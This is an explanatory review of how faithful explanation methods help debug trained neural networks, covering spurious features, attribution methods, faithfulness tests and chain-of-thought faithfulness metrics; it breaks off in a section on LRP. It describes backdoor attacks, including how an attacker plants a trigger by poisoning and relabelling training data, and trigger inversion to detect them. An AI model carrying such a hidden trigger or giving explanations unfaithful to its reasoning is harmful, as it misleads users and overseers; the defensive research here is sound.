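# Using faithful explanations to debug trained neural networks

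## What is a fault in a trained network, and what does an explanation of one look like?

Debugging a neural network means finding out why a trained network errs, or why it gives right answers for a bad reason, and then changing the network to fix the problem. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with numerical weights, often millions of them. A training procedure adjusts these weights until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Programmers can read ordinary software line by line, but they learn almost nothing from looking at a network's weights. Developers therefore use explanation methods, which report what in the input, the network or the training data produced an output. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) claimed that debugging works much better with faithful explanations, which report what the network in fact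 relied on.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network with a known fault to tell birds from dogs. They pasted every bird in the training photographs onto a picture of sky and every dog onto a picture of bamboo forest. The labels gave only the kind of animal, so a network could match them by using either the animal or the background. This one learned the backgrounds. When shown sky and bamboo with no animals, it still told them apart 97 percent of the time. Test photographs with the same pairing of animal and background would never reveal the problem, but a photograph of a dog against the sky might.

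### Where faults come from

Adebayo and colleagues define a bug broadly as contamination in learning or prediction that makes a network give wrong outputs or learn associations that cause errors. They classify bugs by where the contamination enters. Training finds the weights θ that minimise a loss L(X_train, Y_train; θ), which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Prediction applies the trained network f_θ to a new input x_test.

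Defects in the training data can be in the inputs, as with the sky and the bamboo, or in the labels, as when annotators mark some dogs as birds. Defects in the model parameters can arise even when the data are good. For example, a coding error can reset some layers of a trained network to their random starting values before it is used. A test-time defect is in the input, and can occur even when the training data and weights are sound. The input may differ in kind from anything in the training set, such as a photograph of a shoe given to the bird and dog network, or it may have been preprocessed differently from the training data.

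Adebayo (2022), in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, later gave a numerical test. A bug occurs on an example x with true label y when ‖f_θ(x) − y‖ ≥ τ, where the user sets the tolerance τ. With a tolerance of $10,000, pricing a $100,000 house at $95,000 is acceptable, but pricing it at $50,000 is a bug. The test is easy to run, but it catches only errors. The bird and dog network correctly labels a bird in front of sky, so it would show hardly any bugs on its own training photographs. The wider 2020 definition suits explanation-based debugging better, because a developer cannot find a bad association in a list of wrong answers if it has not yet caused any.

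### Spurious features and backdoors

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls the correlation between such a feature and the label spurious, and says a network takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on that correlation. Which features are relevant depends on what the developer wants. If the developer wants to sort photographs by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird is spurious. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and watery backgrounds. Others come from how people collected the data, as when a photographer's signature appears on every waterbird photograph and no landbird photographs.

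Adebayo defines a feature as spurious if its correlation with the label differs between two domains by more than a set tolerance, which a computer can check. For example, a hospital's tag on chest X-rays might correlate with pneumonia at 0.8 in that hospital's data and at 0 in another's. But the check requires data from a second source, and it misses irrelevant features whose correlation with the label is stable, such as water behind the waterbirds in both datasets.

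A backdoor, or trojan, is an association that an attacker plants in a network. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack for users who pay someone else to train a network or who download a trained one. The attacker supplies a network that does well on the user's held-back validation data but gives a wrong output, often one the attacker chose, whenever the input contains a secret pattern called the trigger. In the paper's example, a street-sign classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it carries a particular sticker. To plant the association, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and changes their labels.

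Both faults give one feature undue control over the output. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, define a feature as any function φ that returns 1 or 0 for an input, so "sky in the background" and "red square in the corner" are features in the same sense. They measure control through training. Let g_φ(k) be the average output (say, the margin by which the labelled class wins) on examples with the feature, for networks whose training sets contained exactly k other such examples. The strength of the feature is then

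s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k),

the change that one more example brings. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature. An attacker could paste hats onto photographs of cats, and both the images and the labels would look plausible. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a tennis ball already works as a trigger that nobody planted.

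In practice, spurious features and triggers differ in intent and frequency. A spurious feature usually enters the data by accident and occurs in a large part of a class, and in the bird and dog case it occurs in the whole class. Someone adds a trigger deliberately, typically to about 1 percent of examples. Validation accuracy reveals neither fault, because the spurious feature is also in the validation data, where it still helps the network predict the label, and the trigger is absent from that data.

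Accidental and deliberate faults can overlap. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) study natural backdoors in language models for program code. These arise when an ordinary identifier, such as a variable name, happens to occur with one label in the training data, which makes the model more likely to assign that label to other inputs containing the identifier. No attacker planted the backdoor, but one could find and use it. According to *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), only a few studies have treated poisoning attacks as a spurious correlation problem, though methods against either fault might well work on the other.

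Overall accuracy misses both faults, so developers use other measures. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the network does worst, usually the one that lacks the spurious feature. The bird and dog task has four subgroups, one for each pairing of animal and background. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test photographs have the usual background, and the network classifies all of those correctly and the other 50 incorrectly. Overall accuracy is 95 percent, and worst-group accuracy is 0. For backdoors, developers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. A sensible count excludes inputs for which that output is correct anyway.

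### Kinds of explanation

An attribution scores each input feature (for an image, each pixel) or internal unit by its contribution to an output. F(x) is the network's score for one class on the input x, and x_i is a single feature of x.

The simplest attribution is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from a linear score, wᵀx + b, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives. The score of a pixel is therefore

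M_i = |∂F(x)/∂x_i|.

A large value means that a small change in the pixel would change the class score a lot.

Sensitivity to a small change is not the same as contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the difference with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. At x = 0 the output is 0. It rises with x until x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the only input gets no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. This is the saturation problem. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line to x from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image:

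IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

With baseline 0 and input 2, the line runs through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line, where 2α < 1, and 0 on the second half. The integral is 1/2, and multiplying by 2 − 0 gives an attribution of 1. This agrees with completeness, Sundararajan and colleagues' term for the property that the attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), here 1 − 0. The attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. The factor (x_i − x′_i) is 0 for any pixel that equals its baseline value, so with a black baseline, a black patch has an attribution of 0 even if it is the trigger.

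Gradients are also noisy. SmoothGrad averages them over N copies of the input, each with its own random noise n_j:

SG_i(x) = (1/N) Σ_j g_i(x + n_j),

where g is the gradient or another attribution, such as integrated gradients. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, describe two variants. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each estimate before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the estimates instead of their mean. The literature is not uniform here, since Adebayo and colleagues describe the squared version as the square of the average. If two noisy copies give a pixel the gradients 3 and −3, squaring first yields 9 and squaring last yields 0. (Squaring first equals the square of the average plus the variance.) Squared scores also lose their sign, and with it the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against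 it.

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP need only the network's outputs for altered inputs, not its gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moving a grey square across an image to see whether the network was locating the object or using its surroundings. A region's score is the drop in the class probability when the square covers it.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many random variants of the input. For an image, it does this by switching patches of neighbouring pixels on and off. It then fits a simple model, usually linear, to the network's outputs on those variants and uses the simple model's weights as the scores. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes its scores from cooperative game theory, treating the features as players and the output as their joint payoff. A feature's Shapley value is the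 change in output when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added one at a time. There are n! orders for n features, so SHAP approximates the average.

Sundararajan and colleagues give a case where integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree. Let F be the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each feature, because neither raises the output alone. Both sets of scores add up to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either one somewhat subjective.

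Other explanations use concepts that a person can name, such as "bamboo", rather than the pixels of a single image. In concept sensitivity, or TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the developer collects images with and without the concept and fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets using their activations h in one layer of the network. The classifier's weight vector v is the concept direction. The sensitivity of class k at input x is ∇_h F_k(h(x)) · v, which is positive when a small step towards the concept raises the class score.

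The influence of a training example z on a test input is how much the loss on that input would change if the network were retrained without z. Retraining for every example takes too much computation, so influence functions estimate the change from derivatives. The derivation Adebayo sets out assumes that the loss is strictly convex in the weights, and so has at most one minimum, but the loss of a deep network is not strictly convex.

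An explanation can also be a synthesised input. Simonyan and colleagues kept the weights fixed and searched for the image I that maximises F(I) − λ‖I‖², where the second term keeps the pixel values small. Trigger inversion, which Chen and colleagues use, similarly searches for a pattern t that, when inserted into clean inputs x, minimises the average loss L(f_θ(x ⊕ t), y) for a chosen label y. If the loss for one label is far lower than for all the others, that label is probably the attacker's target.

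Finally, a developer can look at features inside the network. Zeiler and Fergus did this by projecting the activity of single feature maps back onto the pixels. A feature map is a group of units that apply one filter across the whole image. The image patches that activated one map in the fifth layer most strongly seemed to have little in common, but the projection highlighted the grass behind the objects.

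### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind an output, and plausible if it convinces people. He and colleagues define faithfulness more concretely for attributions, which are faithful if the features they identify are the ones the model relies on for its decision.

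Suppose a method marks the dog's face when the bird and dog network labels a dog. The map looks right, so a developer will probably approve the network. A faithful map would mark the bamboo and look wrong, because the network is at fault. A developer who chooses methods by how sensible their maps look will therefore tend to choose ones that hide faults. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly suggest that when a judge receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

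Some researchers argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so for some inputs it will differ from what the network does. In practice, a method needs to be faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they assess faithfulness through proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

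### The debugging loop

Adebayo defines debugging as detecting and fixing a model's mistakes. Debugging with explanations has four steps, which a developer repeats until the last one succeeds.

1. Detect. The developer establishes that something is wrong, for instance from a low worst-group accuracy or from a label that trigger inversion reaches too easily.
2. Locate. An explanation identifies the background, patch, concept direction, internal unit or training examples behind the fault.
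3. Repair. The developer changes the data, the training objective, the weights or the activations. For the bird and dog network that could mean adding dogs against the sky; for a backdoor, training on triggered images with their true labels.
4. Re-test. The developer measures worst-group accuracy or attack success rate again, along with accuracy on ordinary inputs, which a clumsy repair can lower.

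The last two steps also provide evidence about the explanation. Adebayo, following a paper by Jonas and Kording on whether a neuroscientist could understand a microprocessor, argues that a person who can repair a broken system understands it. One objection is that switching a device off and on often fixes it without requiring any understanding. Adebayo replies that such fixes are unreliable and will often fail to prevent the next breakdown. But a developer can similarly retrain a neural network on fresh data and remove the fault without learning what it was. A successful repair is therefore good evidence for an explanation only if the same repair method would have worked less well with a worse explanation or none.

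## How can a faithful explanation be told from a plausible one?

Looking at an explanation does not show whether it is faithful, because a map that marks the wrong thing may accurately describe a faulty network. Comparing the explanation with human judgement has the same drawback. ERASER, a benchmark for language tasks, scores explanations by how well they match the words that human annotators marked as evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that attribution methods that do well on tests of the model itself often fail to find those words. The methods may be wrong, or the model may have relied on different words from the annotators, and the annotations do not show which. Researchers therefore change the input, the network or the training data, and check whether the explanation fits the resulting change in behaviour.

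### Deleting and inserting features

The most common tests alter the input. Let X̂ be the features of an input X that a method scores highest, usually the top 10 percent, and let F_target be the network's probability for the class being explained. He and colleagues set out three versions. The deletion test, which they call reduction, removes the marked features:

ρ_red = F_target(X ⊖ X̂) − F_target(X).

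The insertion test, or synthesis, pastes them onto an all-black image X′:

ρ_syn = F_target(X′ ⊕ X̂) − F_target(X′).

The augmentation test pastes them onto another test image X″, chosen at random from those with a different label:

ρ_aug = F_target(X″ ⊕ X̂) − F_target(X″).

If the explanation is faithful, ρ_red should be strongly negative and the other two strongly positive.

The deletion test works as intended on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Deleting the pixels that occlusion scored highest lowered the probability by 75.71 points, while deleting the same number of random pixels lowered it by 1.02. The test fails on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, where random deletion lowered the probability by 64.58 points, more than any of the ten methods that He and colleagues tried. The input gradient came closest at 53.11 points, and LIME reached only 27.15. The augmentation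 test hardly separated the methods. Their scores on CIFAR-10 ranged from 1.06 to 1.96 points, and random selection scored 1.62.

He and colleagues call this problem random dominance. Their clearest example is a network that detects vulnerabilities in program code. It classified one snippet as vulnerable with a probability of 100 percent. Deleting the 20 percent of words that the input gradient scored highest lowered the probability by 72.33 points, deleting those that integrated gradients scored highest lowered it by 72.39, and deleting a random 20 percent lowered it by 88.13. The two gradient methods had picked very different words, so their nearly equal results are little help in deciding which is right. A random choice contains no information about the network, so a test in which it scores best cannot be measuring faithfulness.

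The likely cause is that the altered inputs fall outside the training distribution. The network wasn't trained on photographs with holes in them, so its output may drop because the image is unusual rather than because the missing pixels mattered. He and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with an out-of-distribution detector. It flagged 10.15 percent of the unaltered test images, 58.66 percent of images from the augmentation test, 64.24 percent from the deletion test and 99.99 percent from the insertion test.

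The pattern of the deleted pixels probably matters too. Occlusion and LIME score whole patches, and both were among the three methods with the smallest drops on CIFAR-10. Deleting a patch leaves the rest of the photograph intact, whereas random deletion removes pixels all over it. The ranking may therefore depend as much on how scattered the deleted pixels are as on which pixels are deleted.

### Removing features and retraining

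Hooker and colleagues tried to separate missing information from strangeness with a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain). It has four steps.

1. Score every pixel in every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of pixels, from 10 to 90 percent, with the average colour value.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
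4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the method.

The retrained networks have seen images with deleted pixels throughout training, so a drop in their accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels carried information. On ImageNet, the original network's accuracy was 76.68 percent. Randomly deleting 90 percent of the pixels reduced accuracy to 0.5 percent without retraining, but only to 63.53 percent with it. Most of the drop without retraining therefore occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the network.

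Hooker and colleagues also made an artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, even though the first features removed were useless. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75 percent of the features and only the informative ones were left.

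On all three image datasets, the basic methods did worse than random selection: the input gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network). They also did no better than a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random.

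ROAR has a serious weakness for debugging because it measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one that the method explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. For example, a faithful map for the network that told birds from dogs by the sky and the bamboo marks the background. When the background is removed, a new network can learn the animals instead, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a poor score. ROAR measures whether pixels are informative about the label, but a developer needs to know whether the original network used them.

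Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another problem. Suppose someone processes a map without consulting the network or the data, for instance by blurring it. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, this cannot add information about the network. It can nevertheless improve the ROAR score, as a case with two pixels shows. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent coin flips, and let the label be Y = X₁. An explanation gives the scores (2, 1) if the network relies on X₁ and (1, 2) if it relies on X₂, so it reveals perfectly which pixel the network uses. ROAR deletes the higher-scoring pixel, and in the second case X₁ survives and still predicts the label. Now replace the scores (A₁, A₂) with

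(A₁ + A₂, A₁ + A₂ − ε),

where ε is a small positive number. The result is (3, 3 − ε) for both networks. ROAR now always deletes X₁, nothing is left that predicts the label, and the score is as good as it can be, although the map no longer contains any information about the network.

The same thing happens with real images. Song and colleagues blurred the maps of several methods and baselines on three datasets, and the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. On ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce such confounds, it improved in 78 of 81. Blurring seems to help because compact holes destroy more information than scattered ones. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 70.99 percent accuracy when half the pixels were missing at random, but only 28.15 percent when a random rectangle covering half the image was missing. I suggested the opposite bias for deletion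 without retraining, where scattered holes seem to do better. The advantage of compact holes also casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tend to remove whole objects.

### Randomising the network

A tester can alter the network instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output toward the input, and compared the new saliency maps with the original. If a map depends on what the network learned, it should change a lot.

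The input gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed because their maps did not change however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues then trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training images. When a network was trained this way on handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. A method like this can look convincing but be useless for debugging, because its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which also picks out the object in a photograph without using the network.

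In a 2020 debugging study, Adebayo and colleagues repeated the weight test on VGG-16, a standard image network, with more methods. DeconvNet, PatternNet, Pattern Attribution and some variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which all modify the backward pass, were also insensitive to the weights in the higher layers. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that the calculation in such methods converges to a rank-1 matrix. A rank-1 matrix produces the same pattern from any signal, apart from its sign and strength, so the contribution of the higher layers is lost.

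Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores changed, and the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost at once. The outline remained partly because the method multiplies by the input, so the shape of the input shows through whatever the gradients are. A developer who only looks at the map from a network with random weights could easily mistake it for a good explanation.

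Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that researchers should not use the test to rank methods. Their first objection concerns noise. The test often compares maps A and B by their structural similarity, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. For two maps of independent noise the covariance is zero, so the similarity is close to zero and the test counts this as a success. Noisy methods such as the input gradient benefit from this.

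Their other objection is that a faithful map should stay partly the same after randomisation. If the network is g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part and g is the upper part that the tester randomises, then a pixel that does not affect φ cannot affect the output, whatever g is. A faithful method must therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after. Networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, change even less. In ResNet-34, one such network, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated.

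Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with a deletion test that replaces patches of the image with blurred versions, to keep the altered images closer to real ones. The two tests gave very different results. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did much better on the deletion test than the input gradient and integrated gradients did.

I think the randomisation test can justify rejecting a method but not choosing one. If a map is the same for a trained network and for one with random upper layers, it cannot reveal a fault in those layers, however well it scores on other tests. A map that does change may be faithful or just noisy.

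### Trend tests

He et al. designed three tests to avoid random dominance. In each, the network's behaviour changes gradually over a series of steps, and the tester measures whether the explanation changes with it. Two of the tests use a backdoor, because the person who plants its trigger knows where the trigger is.

The evolving-model-with-backdoor test starts with a clean trained network.

1. Continue training on data that include triggered examples, and save a copy of the network (a checkpoint) at regular intervals.
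2. Show each checkpoint the same triggered input and record the probability of the attacker's chosen label. This gives a series P, which rises as the network learns the trigger.
3. Explain each checkpoint's output and take the 10 percent of features with the highest scores. Record the share of the trigger that they cover, s_i = |o_i| / |t|, where t is the set of trigger features and o_i the marked features among them. This gives a series S.
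4. Compute the Pearson correlation of the two series,

ρ(P, S) = cov(P, S) / (σ_P σ_S),

which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and near 0 if they are unrelated.

In one example, the correlation was 0.979 for the input gradient and 0.607 for LIME.

The partial-trigger test keeps one backdoored network and changes the input. The tester adds the trigger to a clean input in steps of 10 percent until all of it is present, and again correlates the probability of the chosen label with the explanation's coverage of the trigger. In one example, the correlation was 0.948 for integrated gradients and −0.880 for the input gradient. The input gradient therefore covered less of the trigger as the network responded to it more, an effect the saturation problem would produce.

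The evolving-model test needs no backdoor. The tester saves checkpoints during ordinary training and records the loss l_i and the set of marked features F_i at each one. The two series are the changes between neighbouring checkpoints:

ΔL_i = |l_i − l_{i−1}| and ΔF_i = 1 − |F_i ∩ F_{i−1}| / |F|,

where |F| is the number of marked features. When the loss settles down, the explanation should too.

Selecting features at random does not improve a method's score on the backdoor tests, because a random 10 percent of features covers about 10 percent of the trigger at every step, which leaves no trend to correlate. The triggered inputs also resemble ones that the network has trained on, although this is less true of partial triggers and of the first, clean checkpoint.

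The ten methods were the input gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared applied to integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) and DeepLIFT (which compares the network's activations on an input with those on a reference input). The table gives some of the highest scores, averaged over the three tests.

| Task (dataset) | Trigger | Highest average correlations |
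|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | White square | SmoothGrad-Squared with integrated gradients 0.86; integrated gradients 0.82; occlusion 0.75 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | White square | SmoothGrad-Squared with integrated gradients 0.71; occlusion 0.71; integrated gradients 0.62 |
| Outlining objects (MSCOCO 2017) | White square | Integrated gradients 0.68 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Added sentence | Integrated gradients 0.82; SmoothGrad 0.75; VarGrad 0.72 |
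| PDF malware (Mimicus) | 4 of 135 features | Input gradient 0.66; SmoothGrad-Squared with integrated gradients 0.63 |
| Vulnerable code (VulDeePecker) | Loop that never runs | Integrated gradients 0.45; SmoothGrad-Squared with integrated gradients 0.30 |

He and colleagues also tested Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs, and DAMD, a dataset of Android malware. LIME and Kernel SHAP did worst on Tiny ImageNet, and the gradient-based methods generally beat them on DAMD. Across four image networks with between 2.3 and 23.5 million weights, network size made less difference than the complexity of the data. LIME's scores on CIFAR-10 improved as it divided the image into more patches and drew more random variants, up to about 70 patches and 500 variants.

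No method did well on every task. Integrated gradients was strong on images and film reviews but poor on PDF malware, where every feature is 0 or 1. He and colleagues describe SmoothGrad-Squared with integrated gradients as highly faithful in all their scenarios, but its average correlations of 0.49 on film reviews and 0.30 on code hardly support that, since their own scale classes correlations between 0.3 and 0.5 as small. So the trend tests also found no method that a developer could rely on for vulnerable code, where random deletion beat the explanations.

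The backdoor tests work only if the network learned the trigger. Attack success rates ranged from 92.1 percent on Tiny ImageNet to 100 percent on several other datasets, but a high rate does not show that the network uses the whole trigger. If it learned only one corner of the white square, a faithful explanation would mark only that corner, and its coverage of the trigger would be low. He et al. therefore recommend simple triggers that can be recovered by trigger inversion.

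Two of the tests also need checkpoints, though He and colleagues found 5 to 10 sufficient. Someone who has downloaded a finished network can make checkpoints for the backdoor test by training the network further, but the evolving-model test needs checkpoints from the original training. Experimenters also have some freedom in choosing which checkpoints to use. He and colleagues chose the intervals partly so that the known trend would look as expected, and they replaced checkpoints that deviated strongly from it with neighbouring ones, though they say this was rarely necessary.

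The measures themselves also have limits. Correlation does not depend on scale, so a method whose coverage of the trigger rises from 2 to 4 percent in step with the probability scores as well as one whose coverage rises from 10 to 90 percent. The evolving-model test does not check where the marked features are, so a method could score well while marking the wrong ones throughout. White squares may also favour integrated gradients because, with a black baseline, the factor (x_i − x′_i) is largest for white pixels. He and colleagues got similar rankings with other trigger patterns, which makes this less worrying.

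Test results for integrated gradients conflict sharply. It did worse than random under ROAR, had a mixed result when the weights were random, lost to guided backpropagation on Binder and colleagues' deletion test, and was among the best on images in the trend tests. A developer who picks a method because it passed a faithfulness test therefore needs to know which test it passed.

### Tests with a known answer

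Some researchers avoid these proxies by building cases in which they already know the right explanation. For text classifiers, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends a protocol by Bastings and colleagues. They plant a word that predicts the label, verify that the trained model uses it, and check whether an explanation method ranks it near the top. Without the verification, a method might get a bad score for ranking a word low when the model never learned to use it.

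*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) does something similar for images, placing filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds. The backgrounds do not predict the shape, so any score that a method gives them counts as an error. In ordinary photographs, such a score may be correct because the network may really be using the background. However, the benchmark treats the whole shape as the correct map, so it could penalise a faithful map of a network that recognises a triangle from one corner, as some networks might.

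For tables of numbers, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates data from a known formula. In its linear dataset only 5 of the 20 features matter, and the true share of feature j in the score for class c is

|W_cj(x_j − x̄_j)| / Σ_l |W_cl(x_l − x̄_l)|,

where W holds the weights of the formula, x̄ is the average input and the sum runs over the five features. But the methods explain a network trained on these data, which may have learned a different formula. The benchmark uses only test examples that the network classifies correctly, about 921 of 1,000 in the linear case. That makes the problem smaller without removing it, since the sky and bamboo network was also right about most of its examples.

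*XAI-Units* (2025) removes this gap by using networks with hand-set weights, so the right attribution follows from the network itself. But these networks may be quite unlike trained ones.

Even complete knowledge of a network does not always determine the right attribution. For example, when the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, integrated gradients and the Shapley value can divide the credit differently. Resetting one feature at a time from the input (1, 3) to a baseline of 0 gives a third answer, in which each feature seems to deserve full credit because resetting either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. A benchmark therefore has to use one convention. XAI-Units calculates its answers relative to a baseline, while *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines importance by intervention, as a component's marginal contribution to the prediction.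 A method may lose points on such a benchmark because it follows a different convention. Attributing importance to a feature that has no effect is a much clearer error, and probably a more serious one for debugging.

### Explanations in words

Language models can also explain their answers in words, either afterwards or through a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps written before the answer. Many tests of these explanations resemble the deletion test. The tester cuts the chain short (early answering), replaces it with dots (filler tokens) or inserts an error (adding mistakes). If the answer depends on the chain, the probability of the original answer should fall. Rewording the chain without changing its meaning (paraphrasing) should not change the answer. Another test, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to compare how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation.

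Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested the tests. They edit a model in two ways that lead to the same answer for different reasons. One edited model has Rihanna as a researcher and the other has Rihanna as a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer no. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second. A good metric F should give the faithful explanation ε̄ a higher score than the unfaithful one ε̃, and the share of pairs Z for which it does is its causal diagnosticity:

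D(F) = (1/|Z|) Σ_i 1[F(ε̄_i) > F(ε̃_i)].

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven faithfulness metrics on two models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights and Gemma 2 with 9 billion, across four tasks: fact checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step reasoning. Guessing would score 0.50, and no metric was significantly better than that in all eight combinations of model and task. The filler tokens metric scored 0.824 on fact checking with Qwen but 0.280 with Gemma. Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric. It scored above 0.50 in all eight combinations, but the difference was significant in only five. On multi-step reasoning, no metric was significantly better than guessing.

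Some of the scores were close to zero, far below chance, because several metrics only return "faithful" or "unfaithful", and the formula counts a failure when both explanations get the same verdict. When Zaman and Srivastava used the change in probability instead, the filler tokens score rose from 0.008 to the 0.824 above.

The method also depends on the edits working, so they checked whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. It nearly always did on fact checking, but less than half the time on analogies, so the analogy scores mean little. In the main experiments, they put the new facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. When they changed Qwen's weights instead, the score of filler tokens on fact checking fell from 0.824 to 0.459. I think the results are good evidence that these metrics are unreliable,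 but I wouldn't use them to rank the metrics.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, asked whether training a model to improve on one faithfulness metric also improves it on others. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one metric, and trained the model to prefer those with high scores, using three models and two multiple-choice datasets. Among the four metrics computed by corrupting the chain, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. If the metrics had nothing in common, we would expect improvement in about half.

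Training on one metric can worsen the score on another. Training on the adding-mistakes metric made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because a good paraphrasing score requires the answer to stay the same when the chain changes, while a good score on the other three metrics requires the answer to change. A model can become more sensitive to every change in the chain, including changes that should not matter.

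A different kind of metric did better. It measures whether the answer changes after the model unlearns the knowledge behind one reasoning step. Training on this metric improved the other metrics in 24 of 30 cases on one dataset and 23 of 25 on the other. Sun and colleagues caution that this shows agreement between metrics, not that any of them is valid, since nobody knows the model's true reasoning in these experiments. The unlearning metric also covers only knowledge that appears in the chain of thought, so it can't detect a spurious cue that influenced the answer but was never mentioned, which is the case a developer would most want to catch.

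## Can explanations locate a spurious feature that nobody suspected?

Researchers have used explanations to discover spurious features that nobody knew were in the data. But in controlled experiments, people who looked at explanations generally did not reject a faulty network unless someone had told them what to look for, and often not even then. Much of the difference between these results comes from which images people inspect.

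### What explanations have uncovered

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model. Both recognised horses accurately. To explain their decisions, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the output and shares out the class score among the pixels. Each unit j passes its share R_j to the units i that feed it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

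R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j.

For example, a unit with a relevance of 6 that received contributions of 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. The pixel scores add up to the class score, and people usually view them as a heatmap laid over the image.

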